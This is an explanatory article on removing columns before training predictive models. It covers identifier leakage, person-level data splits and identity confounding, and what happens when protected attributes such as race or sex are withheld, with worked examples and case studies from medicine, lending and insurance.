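# Removing features before training a predictive model: identifiers, demographic attributes and correlated variables

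## What removing a feature does to a model

Feature removal means deleting columns from a dataset before training a predictive model on it. Each row of the dataset is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column records one fact about every case, such as age, blood pressure or postcode. One column holds the outcome to be predicted, such as whether the patient developed diabetes or the borrower repaid. The columns the model uses to predict it are its features, or predictors. Analysts delete columns for privacy, fairness and simplicity, but the result often differs from what they intended because the remaining columns may carry much of the same information.

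### How a model learns from a table

Training fits a rule to the rows of data. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the rule multiplies each feature by a number (its coefficient), adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the coefficients until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Decision trees and neural networks use more flexible rules, but their predicted probability should also equal the share of positive outcomes among cases with the same features. If 8 of every 100 fifty-year-old smokers in a large table had a heart attack within ten years, a good model that uses only age and smoking status gives a fifty-year-old smoker a risk of about 8%.

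A flexible enough rule can also memorise its training rows. *Cross-validation*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case, a model that repeats its training labels and so scores perfectly on those rows but predicts nothing useful about any others. Analysts therefore set some rows aside before training and score the model on these held-out rows. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses data from the same population as the training rows, from external validation, which uses people from a different place, period or setting.

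### Three kinds of column that analysts delete

Identifiers, such as patient numbers, account numbers and hospital codes, name a record, a person or a site. Analysts delete them to protect privacy and to stop the model from memorising individuals, which can cause leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the outcome that the model could not legitimately have in real use.

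Protected attributes are characteristics on which discrimination law restricts decisions, such as race, sex or age. They are removed for fairness, legal compliance or both. European rules prohibit insurers from using gender to set prices, according to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022). American medicine has also been moving away from using race. The standard estimate of kidney function has largely dropped it, and the American Heart Association has released heart-risk equations without it, according to *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). In the Undark opinion piece *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist recalls dreading the on-screen question "Black, White, or other?" that the older heart calculation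 required. Researchers call the idea that removing a protected attribute makes a model fair "fairness through unawareness". A model trained without the attribute is called blind, and one trained with it is called aware.

Analysts also remove features that correlate strongly with others, such as waist circumference when the table already includes body weight. A model with fewer features takes less computation to run and is easier to read. Strong correlation among features (collinearity) also makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

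### The averaging formula

One formula covers all of these deletions. Let Y be the outcome, A the deleted column and X the features that remain. Write E[Y | X, a] for the average outcome among people who have features X and the value a in the deleted column; for a yes-or-no outcome this is simply their risk. Write P(a | X) for the share of people with features X who have the value a. Then

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(a | X) · E[Y | X, a]

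The prediction without A is the average of the A-specific predictions, weighted by how common each value of A is among people with the same values of the other features. This identity is the law of total probability or, in its general form, the tower property of conditional expectation, and it requires no causal assumptions.

Suppose 1,000 people have identical remaining features. The first group has 750 people and a 10% risk, so it produces 75 cases. The second has 250 people and a 20% risk, so it produces 50. The overall risk is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%, which matches the formula (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20%). A blind model can't tell these people apart, so it predicts 12.5% for all of them, which is 2.5 percentage points too high for the first group and 7.5 too low for the second. The error is larger for the smaller group because the average is closer to the larger group's risk.

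Suppose that the table also contains a postcode, that the two groups live in different areas, and that risk within each group is the same everywhere. The weights then vary by postcode.

| Share of similar people who are in the first group | Blind prediction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 95% | 10.5% |
| 75% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 17.5% |
| 5% | 19.5% |
| 0% | 20% |

In the top and bottom rows, the remaining features reveal the group completely. One weight is 1 and the other is 0, so the average equals the group's own risk, and the blind model gives exactly the same prediction as the aware model. A proxy is a feature, or combination of features, from which the deleted attribute can be partly reconstructed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as a typical example. Lindholm and colleagues stress that nobody has to program the reconstruction. It happens automatically because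 the weights P(a | X) are part of the definition of the blind price.

Deleting a protected attribute also leaves predictions unchanged when the attribute adds no predictive information to the remaining features. In an example from *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), the protected attribute has a correlation of 0.9 with one of two remaining features, but the expected claim depends only on the other. The group-specific predictions are all equal, so any weighted average of them gives the same price, and the blind and aware prices are the same. A strong correlation with a protected attribute is therefore not enough to show that a blind model is using a feature as a stand-in for it.

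At the other extreme, removing the feature destroys the signal. Suppose applicants have one of two income patterns, and two groups are equally common in each. With the first pattern, 90% of group A and 10% of group B repay. With the second, the rates are reversed. A model without group membership would then predict a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a lending example of this sort, in which a bank that requires a repayment probability above 50% lends to nobody.

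If A is an identifier, each value belongs to one person, so the A-specific prediction is that person's own recorded outcome. Deleting the column replaces it with an average over similar people, which is what a new patient needs. But if date of birth, postcode and admission date together identify a single row, the average includes only that row and the model can still memorise its outcome. When A is a correlated predictor, it helps if the remaining columns determine its value. A table that records height in both centimetres and inches loses no predictive information when one of the two is removed.

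The formula describes the best prediction that a set of columns allows, and a fitted model only approximates it. Coots and colleagues applied it directly by running a lung cancer calculator four times for each person, changing only race, and averaging the four risks, weighted by each race's estimated probability given the other inputs. They add that training a new model without race would be better in practice, and that it might show less error by group if it included other features that correlate with race. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, object to the assumption that models recover true probabilities. Several models can fit the same data about equally well while treating groups differently, and in their experiments blind models were often almost as accurate as aware ones. The objection seems right but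 limited. The formula still explains where a loss comes from, but measuring the loss requires comparing fitted models.

### Four senses of validity

Calling a model more valid after removing a feature can mean any of four things, and the same removal can improve one of them and worsen another.

The narrowest goal of removing a feature is an accurate test score, one that matches what the model would achieve on new cases from the same population. Deleting an identifier may lower the test score and make it more accurate, in which case the drop corrects an overestimate and does not reflect a loss of skill.

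Another is correct interpretation, meaning that what an analyst reads off the model is true of the world. Analysts read coefficients or feature importance, a score for how much the trained model relies on each feature. In the postcode example, area makes no difference to risk within each group, but the blind model's predicted risk rises from 10.5% in one area to 19.5% in another, so area appears to matter a great deal. The postcode stands in for the deleted column, much as coefficients in a linear model absorb the effect of a withheld attribute.

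A model that is accurate overall may not be equally accurate for each group. The blind figure of 12.5% is right for the thousand people as a whole but wrong for both groups. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in survey data on about 18,000 American adults. When a model based on age and body mass index estimated a 1% risk of diabetes, about 1% of all people with that score had the disease, but about 2% of Asian Americans with that score did. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that gender-blind tools for predicting reoffending similarly tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men.

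Removing a feature can also affect how well a model performs on data from other places and later years. The weights P(a | X) come from the training population, and Lindholm and colleagues point out that the mix of customers differs from one insurer to the next. If the blind model above is used in a town where only 25% of similar people belong to the first group, it still predicts 12.5%, but the true average risk there is 17.5%. An aware model would stay correct if the risk within each group had not changed.

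### The measures

Most comparisons of models with and without a feature rely on a few measures. ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model that Van Calster and colleagues use as their example, illustrates most of them. It estimates before surgery how likely a tumour is to be malignant, and the test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer.

AUC (also called AUROC) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so in 91% of pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the woman with cancer had the higher predicted risk. AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though every risk would then look too low to call for major surgery. In the thousand-person worked example, the blind model has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives everyone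 the same score, and the aware model has an AUC of about 0.59.

Calculating error rates requires a threshold, the predicted risk at which someone acts. The false-negative rate is the share of true cases below the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases at or above it. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX missed 20 of the 434 cancers, a false-negative rate of 4.6%, and flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours, a false-positive rate of 35.7%.

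The threshold also determines whether a deletion affects anyone's treatment. With a threshold of 15% in the worked example, the aware model flags the 250 people in the second group and catches 50 of the 125 cases, while the blind model flags nobody. With a threshold of 5%, both models flag everyone. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski (2021) argues more generally that dropping a predictive column can never improve decisions for patients, and that it harms them whenever the column would have changed the best treatment for some. His argument assumes accurate risk estimates and clinicians who aim only at their patients' well-being, and critics of race-based calculators doubt that both hold in practice.

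When the outcome is a quantity rather than a yes or no, R-squared is the share of its variation that the model explains. For example, a model of exam marks with an R-squared of 0.30 explains 30% of the variation in marks between students.

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to be cases. ADNEX had a high AUC but underestimated the risk of cancer, with 23% more cancers observed than it predicted. Analysts can check calibration overall or within each group, and the blind model in the worked example is calibrated overall but not within each group.

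Predictions can be calibrated within every group and still be poor. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that an analyst can pool low-risk and high-risk people, give them all the average, and keep the scores calibrated. Höltgen and Oliver give an example in which four equally common types of people have true probabilities of 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%, and a decision-maker accepts anyone at 50% or above. Under the true probabilities, the last two types are accepted. If the first three types are pooled at their average of 45%, only the last type is accepted, and if all four are pooled at 51.25%, everyone is accepted. The predictions are calibrated in each case. Deleting a column pools people in the same way, so a good calibration plot is weak evidence that the deletion did no harm.

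## Removing identifiers and splitting the data by person

A patient number does not help a model predict held-out rows if the clinic assigns numbers at random and each patient has only one row, because none of the held-out numbers appeared in training. If either condition fails, an identifier can raise the test score, and deleting the column often leaves much of the problem in place.

### How an identifier raises a test score

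Suppose 20 patients have ten recordings each, and an analyst randomly assigns half of the 200 recordings to the training set and the rest to the test set. With this record-level split, almost every patient has recordings in both sets. A decision tree that uses the patient number can learn from the training recordings that patient 7 has the disease, then classify that patient's test recordings correctly. Its test score is close to perfect, but what it has learned doesn't help diagnose a new patient.

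ID numbers that correlate with the outcome are a problem even when each person has only one row. Many systems issue numbers in sequence, so a number shows roughly when someone registered. If a study enrolled its cancer patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a low number predicts cancer, even in the held-out rows, because they come from the same sequence. Privacy measures can create this problem. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, warn that a computer-generated number that replaces a social security number can reveal when and where someone registered.

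Site and batch codes can predict the outcome because case mix differs between sites and batches. Suppose a specialist hospital and a screening clinic each contribute 1,000 patients, and 400 of the hospital's patients and 10 of the clinic's have cancer. A model that uses only the site code gives everyone at the hospital a 40% risk and everyone at the clinic a 1% risk. Its AUC is about 0.80, although it can't distinguish between patients at the same site.

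### The KDD Cup 2008 breast cancer data

For the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, Siemens supplied mammography data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked 102,294 suspicious regions in the images and described each with 117 unexplained numerical features. Contestants had to predict which regions were cancerous. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, the winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), describe what they found when they plotted the regions against patient number.

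| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% (18 patients) |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The winners chose the boundary of 4,870,000 after looking at the outcomes. That would normally be a reason to doubt the pattern, but it also held in the competition's test data. They guessed that the ranges came from different institutions, such as a screening centre and a treatment hospital. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

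In the first task, contestants ranked the regions by likelihood of cancer. The score was the share of cancer patients caught, measured over a narrow range of false alarms, and a perfect ranking would earn 0.1. The winners' basic linear model scored 0.0834 without the patient's number range and 0.0882 with it, so adding it raised the average share of cancer patients caught from about 83% to 88%. The winners had split their data by patient for this comparison, but that did not stop the leak, because a new patient's number falls in one of the same ranges.

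The second task was to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. The first cancer patient typically appeared within about 200 names when the model didn't use the number range, and at around 1,100 when it did. The winners submitted 1,020 names.

Perlich and colleagues tested whether deleting the number would have solved the problem. They trained a logistic regression to predict a region's number range from the 117 image features, using only non-cancerous regions because cancer itself would have helped predict the range. The model identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with an AUC of 0.75. Differences in machine calibration could explain this. In the averaging formula, the weights P(a | X) still varied with the remaining features, so any reasonable model could partly infer a patient's source,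 and with it the cancer rate. Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the contestants had probably benefited without knowing it and that every reported score was probably too high.

A number like this may not always be illegitimate. Rosset and colleagues argue that it depends on how patients came to be in each group. If patients ended up in a number range because they had cancer, which seems to be what happened here, using the range reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. If the ranges followed regions with different cancer rates, the information would be legitimate, though a column for region would be better.

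### Columns recorded after the outcome

Some ordinary columns leak in the same way because someone filled them in after the outcome was known. Rosset and colleagues describe a model that predicts sickness from the number of sick days taken. A less obvious case came from their work at IBM on predicting which companies would buy its products. They added text from company websites, but could only get the current version of each site. Companies that had already bought an IBM product often named it on their sites, so the model would have used a consequence of the purchase to predict it.

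The same team won a 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, in which removing codes created a leak. The task was to find hospital records with a diagnosis of hospital-acquired pneumonia. The pneumonia codes contained the answer, so the organisers removed them and left the rest of each record unchanged. A patient whose only diagnosis was pneumonia then had a record marked as medical but with no diagnosis. In the test data, every such record was a positive case.

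Rosset and colleagues estimated that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.83 for the runner-up's whole model. Their winning entry, which included a feature that coded the trace explicitly, reached 0.88, but their automated feature-building software reached the same score without that feature. An analyst could therefore have exploited the leak without noticing it. One clue was that treating the number of diagnosis codes as a category instead of a quantity raised the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.80 to 0.88, a suspiciously large gain for such a small change.

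They propose fixing a moment of prediction for each case and keeping only the values known by then. This is difficult in databases that staff update continually, because a column may hold today's value with no record of what it held a year ago. The contest data had no precise dates, so nobody could have applied the rule to them.

### Records that identify a person without a number

When people contribute several records each, the remaining features can often still identify them after the identifier is removed. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four people and one feature, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a model tested on people it was not trained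 on is right about half the time. But if each person has ten records and the analyst splits the data by record, the model reaches 100% accuracy by learning, for example, that a speed of 0.4 means healthy, because the only person who walks at 0.4 is healthy.

In identity confounding, a model learns to identify people and link them to their diagnoses, so its score can be mistaken for an ability to detect disease. A person-level split avoids this by putting all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set.

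Saeb and colleagues compared record-level and person-level splits on smartphone sensor data from 30 people performing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. With a record-level split, the error rate was about 2% even with data from only two people. With a person-level split, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30 and the largest training sets. Everyone in the dataset performed every activity, so knowing who someone was did not reveal the activity. The model did better with the record-level split because it had already seen how the same people performed each activity.

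They also simulated patients, which let them measure the true error on new people. The person-level estimate was close to this error, while the record-level estimate was far too low, although the gap narrowed as the number of people grew. Almost half of the studies they reviewed on clinical prediction from phones and wearable sensors had split by record.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, November 2026) measured the effect on public Parkinson's datasets. Neither of the two datasets with repeated recordings included the patient's number among the features. The voice data contain 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have the disease. Datta and Miranda Soberanis divided the recordings into five parts (folds), trained an elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero) on four and tested it on the fifth,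 and repeated this with ten different divisions. The two versions differed only in whether all of a person's recordings had to stay in one fold.

The AUC was 0.892 with record-level folds and 0.693 with person-level folds. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.200 is wide, from 0.087 to 0.330, because the dataset has only eight healthy people. The person-level AUC is still well above chance, so some real signal remained.

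The telemonitoring data contain 5,875 recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's, and the task was to predict a clinical score of disease severity. R-squared was 0.105 when the folds were split by recording and −0.037 when they were split by person. A negative R-squared on held-out data means the predictions were worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Across several splits by person, the model's typical error was 9.12 points, compared with 8.91 for predicting the average.

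The features in this dataset included age, sex and 16 voice measurements. Datta and Miranda Soberanis calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, and found that age had by far the largest influence (0.805, against 0.453 for the next feature). Age barely varies within a person but differs between people, so in a group of 42 it nearly identifies the patient. They infer that the record-level model had mostly learned to recognize individual patients. That is plausible, but the SHAP values are indirect evidence because they were calculated for the person-level model, and age may also have a real relationship with severity.

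Splitting by record does not always inflate measured performance this much. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour (2026) used 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people to detect leukaemia. Splitting by image rather than by person raised the AUC by about 0.04. The models were simple classifiers on top of a fixed image network, so they had limited capacity to memorise a patient's cells.

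### Testing for identity confounding

A gap between record-level and person-level scores suggests identity confounding but does not prove it. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, developed a more direct test, which works as follows:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among people, so that all of one person's records receive the same new label.
2. Split the data by record, train the model on the shuffled labels and calculate its AUC on the test records.
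3. Repeat this many times and note the median AUC.
4. Compare the AUC for the real diagnoses with the spread of shuffled results.

Shuffling breaks any link between the features and the disease but keeps the link between the features and the person. Each person has the same shuffled label in the training and test records, so a model that identifies people from their features can still score well. A median near 0.5 indicates little identity confounding, and a median well above 0.5 indicates a lot. The fourth step shows whether the model has also learned something about the disease. If it has, it should score higher with the real diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones.

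Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, using 11 men with the disease and 11 men of similar age without it, each with at least 100 recordings. A model based on voice features had an AUC of 0.952. The median AUC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954, and 58% of the shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one. The model was recognising the men and had apparently learned nothing about Parkinson's. A model based on how they tapped the screen also showed strong identity confounding, but only 1.4% of its shuffled runs matched the real score, so it had learned something about the disease too.

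In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) ran the test on the 32-person voice dataset that Datta and Miranda Soberanis later audited, and the shuffled scores were again far above 0.5. In mPower, the confounding weakened as they added people, because a larger group makes each person harder to identify. Movement data can identify people just as well. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers used a record-level split and trained models to identify the participant, and the models were right every time.

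The test assumes that each person has one fixed label, so it doesn't apply directly when people move between states, for example from mild to severe disease.

### The objection that person-level splits underfit

Not everyone accepts that the person-level score is the right one. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out a dispute between Saeb and colleagues and Max Little, who had reviewed their paper. Little argued that each person's records often form a separate cluster, so removing a whole person from the training data can remove part of the pattern that links features to disease. The model then underfits, meaning that it fails to learn a relationship that exists. On this view, part of the gap exists because person-level scores are too low.

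The Parkinson's audit also tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns than an elastic net. On a single set of person-level folds for the voice data, the elastic net had an AUC of 0.780 and the random forest 0.829, both below the record-level 0.892. On the telemonitoring data, the random forest did much worse than the elastic net, with an R-squared of −0.483. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the gap between record-level and person-level results does not come from using too simple a model.

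That conclusion seems right, but it only partly answers Little. He was concerned about people missing from the training data, and using a more flexible model doesn't add them. The shuffled labels are better evidence because they contain no disease signal to underfit. The mPower voice model still reached 0.954 on them, so identity confounding alone can produce a score that high.

Underfitting also happens. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues increased the tapping group from 22 people to 290, the person-level models became much better at detecting the disease, but the voice models did not, even with 240 people.

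For a diagnostic tool, a low score from a person-level split is useful even in a small study, because it estimates how a model trained on that few people would perform on someone new, whatever the reason for the low score. In their reply, Saeb and colleagues point out that with a record-level split and a small enough group, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of people's noses.

Little was right that a person-level split doesn't remove other kinds of confounding. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, the model can learn to detect age, which works just as well on people it has never seen. Gaël Varoquaux, the paper's other reviewer, adds that the intended use should decide the split. A tool that follows known patients over time may legitimately learn from their past, so each patient's earlier records belong in the training set and their later ones in the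 test set.

### The identifier as a grouping key

The identifier should stay in the dataset but be withheld from the model, because the software that splits the data needs it to keep each person's records together. An analyst who deletes the patient number during routine cleaning can no longer split the data by person and may not notice, because a record-level split runs without warning and gives a better score.

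Every split has to use the key, including the smaller splits inside the training data that analysts use to choose a model's settings. Otherwise, they will choose settings that help the model recognise people. It also helps to check that repeated splits differ. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that GroupKFold, a grouping routine in scikit-learn, assigns people to folds according to how many records they have, so shuffling the rows ten times gave them the same folds each time. A score from a single division is also unreliable. The 0.780 from one set of folds varied between 0.76 and 0.81 depending on how the computer ordered people with equal numbers of recordings, and the average over ten different divisions was the 0.693 reported above.

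A small study can produce false positives even when its data are split by person. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies of 40 participants with no real effect and chose the best of eight candidate models in each. Shuffling the labels to test significance only after this choice gave a false positive in 24% of the simulated studies, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Repeating the whole search for every shuffle reduced this to 4%. On real data, Alve's full procedure supported a depression model based on wrist movement in 55 people (AUC 0.928, p = 0.005), but not one based on phone data from 38 students, only seven of whom were positive cases (AUC 0.636, p = 0.17).

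### Batches that no column records

Splitting by person makes no difference when a table has one row per person, because it is the same as splitting by record. Batch effects can still leak information about the outcome, as they did in the KDD Cup, and sometimes the dataset has no batch column to delete.

The third dataset in the Parkinson's audit is of this kind. It measures gene activity in blood from 40 people with the disease and 19 without. The published data do not record batches, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis noticed an enrolment code in the names of the raw files and used it to sort the samples into two recruitment waves. One wave had 18 patients and 18 healthy people, and the other had 22 patients and one healthy person. Anyone who can tell the waves apart therefore has a good clue to the diagnosis.

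Predicting the wave from gene activity in the whole group would prove little, because a model could succeed by detecting the disease. The test was therefore repeated on only the 40 patients, who all had the same diagnosis, and the AUC was 0.906 (95% interval 0.759 to 1.000). Something about how or when the samples were collected had affected the measurements. Perlich and colleagues used the same method in 2008, when they restricted their test to non-cancerous regions, and it works for any dataset in which an analyst suspects a hidden source.

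The mark did not account for the whole diagnostic signal. In the balanced wave, which had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a model still distinguished them with an AUC of 0.838, almost the same as the 0.844 for the full group. Both figures come from very few people and from an analysis that chose genes within the training folds. Choosing genes on the whole group instead raised the AUC of one model to 0.998.

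### Benchmarks published without patient identifiers

Deleting identifiers before publishing a dataset can make it impossible for anyone else to split it by person. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, October 2026) examined three public collections of brain MRI images that are widely used to train tumour classifiers. Published accuracies on such collections are often above 98%. The two largest of the three have official training and test sets but no patient identifiers, so researchers have usually not checked whether the same patients appear in both sets.

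Vangala and colleagues recovered some of the identities. Many of the tumour images came from a release on the data-sharing site figshare, which stores an anonymous patient code with every image. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, adjusted for brightness and contrast, and calculated its correlation with every figshare image. Where the match was close enough, they copied the patient code. As a check, they confirmed that none of the tumour-free test images, which came from a different source, had a match.

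The figshare release contains 3,064 images from only 233 patients, about 13 each, so a random split of the images will almost certainly put some patients in both the training and test sets. In the most widely used collection, named after its compiler Nickparvar, 201 of the 1,600 test images could be traced to a patient. Of these, 192 (95.5%) had another image of the same patient in the training set. In the second collection, SARTAJ, 28 test images could be traced, and all 28 shared a patient with the training set. The extent of patient overlap among the untraceable images is unknown.

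In the Nickparvar collection, 460 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training set. In SARTAJ, 22.3% of the test images were exact copies of training images.

Surprisingly, removing the 460 near-copies hardly changed the scores. Across nine types of neural network, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) averaged 0.009 higher without them. This does not show that the benchmark is sound, because the cleaned test set still contained other images of the training patients, and Vangala and colleagues could not measure how much those images raised the scores.

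They also found a source effect like the one in the KDD Cup. A model that used only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best neural network. The networks aren't given the file properties, but the pixels may contain similar traces of an image's source, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise tumours.

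Publishing a patient key need not compromise privacy. The figshare codes link images to each other but not to any identifiable person. The KDD Cup shows that such codes should also be random, because numbers that follow the date or place of registration can reveal the outcome.

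## Withholding a protected attribute: how the model responds

Unlike a randomly assigned patient number, sex, race and age often carry information about new patients, because groups differ in their circumstances or because the records describe them differently. When an analyst withholds such an attribute, training shifts part of its effect onto the remaining features. The predicted gap between groups can then shrink or grow, and researchers disagree about whether a smaller gap is fairer.

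### Fairness through unawareness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives a formal definition of fairness through unawareness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the condition as

d(x, a) = d(x, a′)

where d is the decision, x stands for a person's other features, and a and a′ are any two values of the protected attribute. The condition restricts only the inputs. A model can satisfy it and still treat two groups very differently.

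The main criticism of this definition concerns proxies, and it is older than the definition. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) warned about proxies under the name "redundant encodings". Its example was a credit card company that chose which cards to show first-time visitors to its website. A tracking network used data such as location and shopping habits to assign each visitor to one of 66 market segments, and the company could have steered minority customers towards worse offers. The paper proposed instead that similar people should receive similar treatment, under a public definition of who counts as similar for the task. The "awareness" in the title refers to that definition.

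Rules that never mention race have long been used to discriminate. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites the literacy tests that American officials used until the 1960s to keep Black citizens from voting. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites documented discrimination under race-blind policies in education, housing, credit and criminal justice. The standard view today, as in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, is that withholding the protected attribute removes explicit bias but is generally not enough for fairness. This view leaves open whether deleting the column helps a little, does nothing or does harm.

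### How the remaining coefficient changes

A linear model with one other feature gives a precise answer. Suppose the outcome Y depends on a feature X and on group membership A, which is 0 or 1:

Y = bX + gA + noise

Here b is the effect of one more unit of X among people in the same group, and g is the difference between the groups among people with the same X. If X and A correlate, X partly predicts A. Write the best straight-line prediction as c + dX, where d is the slope of A on X. A blind model can't use A, so it has to rely on this prediction instead, as in the averaging formula:

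predicted Y = bX + g(c + dX) = (b + gd)X + gc

The weight on X changes from b to b + gd. Statisticians call the extra term gd omitted-variable bias. The new weight no longer measures the effect of X within a group, but it still gives the most accurate straight-line prediction possible from X alone.

The weight stays the same if d is zero, because X then carries no information about the group. It also stays the same if g is zero, because the group then adds no predictive information beyond X. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that, in the second case, an analyst could train the model on white men alone and it would work for everyone. Representative training data therefore matter most when the protected attribute does add information, which is also when deleting it makes predictions less accurate.

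### One deletion, two opposite results

Suppose b = 2, the two groups are equally large, and X = A + U, where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and does not depend on the group. The average of X is then 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The covariance of A and X is 0.25 and the variance of X is 1.25, so d = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

People in group 1 have higher values of X on average, but if g = −1.5, they do worse than people in group 0 with the same X. The true gap between the group averages is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The blind model's slope is 2 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.7, so it predicts a gap of 1.7, more than three times the true one.

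If g = +1.5, the true gap is 3.5, but the blind slope and the predicted gap are both 2.3. Deleting the attribute therefore narrows this gap, although it widened the other.

In a linear model with any number of features, the blind version keeps a share of g equal to the R-squared of predicting A from the remaining features. In the example that share is 20%, so deleting A removes 80% of g, or 1.2. The gap rises from 0.5 to 1.7 in one case and falls from 3.5 to 2.3 in the other. If the remaining features explain 95% of the variation in A, deleting it removes only 5% of g, and the gap barely changes.

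*Ignorance isn't bliss*, by Reid and O'Callaghan, simulates a hiring process that resembles the first case. Women made up about 34% of the applicants and had less recorded experience than men. The aware model, which used gender, had learned to offset this by lowering the odds for men, and 27% of the people it selected were women. When they deleted gender and retrained the model on experience alone, women's share of those selected fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The blind model treated suitable women like less suitable men with the same short experience. Because Reid and O'Callaghan wrote the simulation themselves, it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

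The formula assumes that X has the same effect in both groups. When the effects differ, a blind model tends to learn the pattern of the larger group. Amir Haeri and Zweig, in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, illustrate this with invented hiring data in which most applicants are men. The best male applicants stand out by their years of experience and the best female applicants by their university grades. A single line that ignores sex classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women, while a separate line for each sex classifies everyone correctly. Amir Haeri and Zweig suggest checking before training whether each feature has the same distribution in both groups, separately among positive and negative cases. A large difference suggests that a blind model may fit the smaller group badly.

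### Training with the attribute and neutralising it afterwards

An analyst can also use the attribute in training and then stop it from affecting anyone's prediction. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) developed this approach for cases in which the law or public opinion rules out features such as race, and correlated features, such as zip codes, are contentious. The analyst fits the aware model, so the weight on X is b rather than b + gd, and then sets A to its average for everyone. In the example the average is 0.5, so the prediction is 2X + 0.5g. The predicted gap is 2 whatever the sign of g.

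The table compares the options. The last column is the average squared error that each model adds to the unavoidable noise.

| Model | Predicted gap if g = −1.5 | Predicted gap if g = +1.5 | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Blind | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Neutralised | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Without A or X | 0 | 0 | 4.06 or 7.06 |

The neutralised model is slightly less accurate than the blind one, because the blind model gains some accuracy by using X to guess the group. Pope and Sydnor emphasise that the neutralised model is far more accurate than a model without X. They tested the method on data from the US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which refers unemployed people to job-search help.

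Actuaries use a more general version. The discrimination-free price, which Lindholm and colleagues introduced, is

Σₐ P\*(a) · E[Y | X, a]

The discrimination-free price uses the averaging formula with weights P\*(a) that are the same for every customer, usually the groups' shares of the whole population. The weights in the blind price depend on X. In the earlier postcode example, the groups had risks of 10% and 20%, and the blind prediction ranged from 10% to 20% by area. If the groups are equally common overall, the discrimination-free prediction is 15% everywhere.

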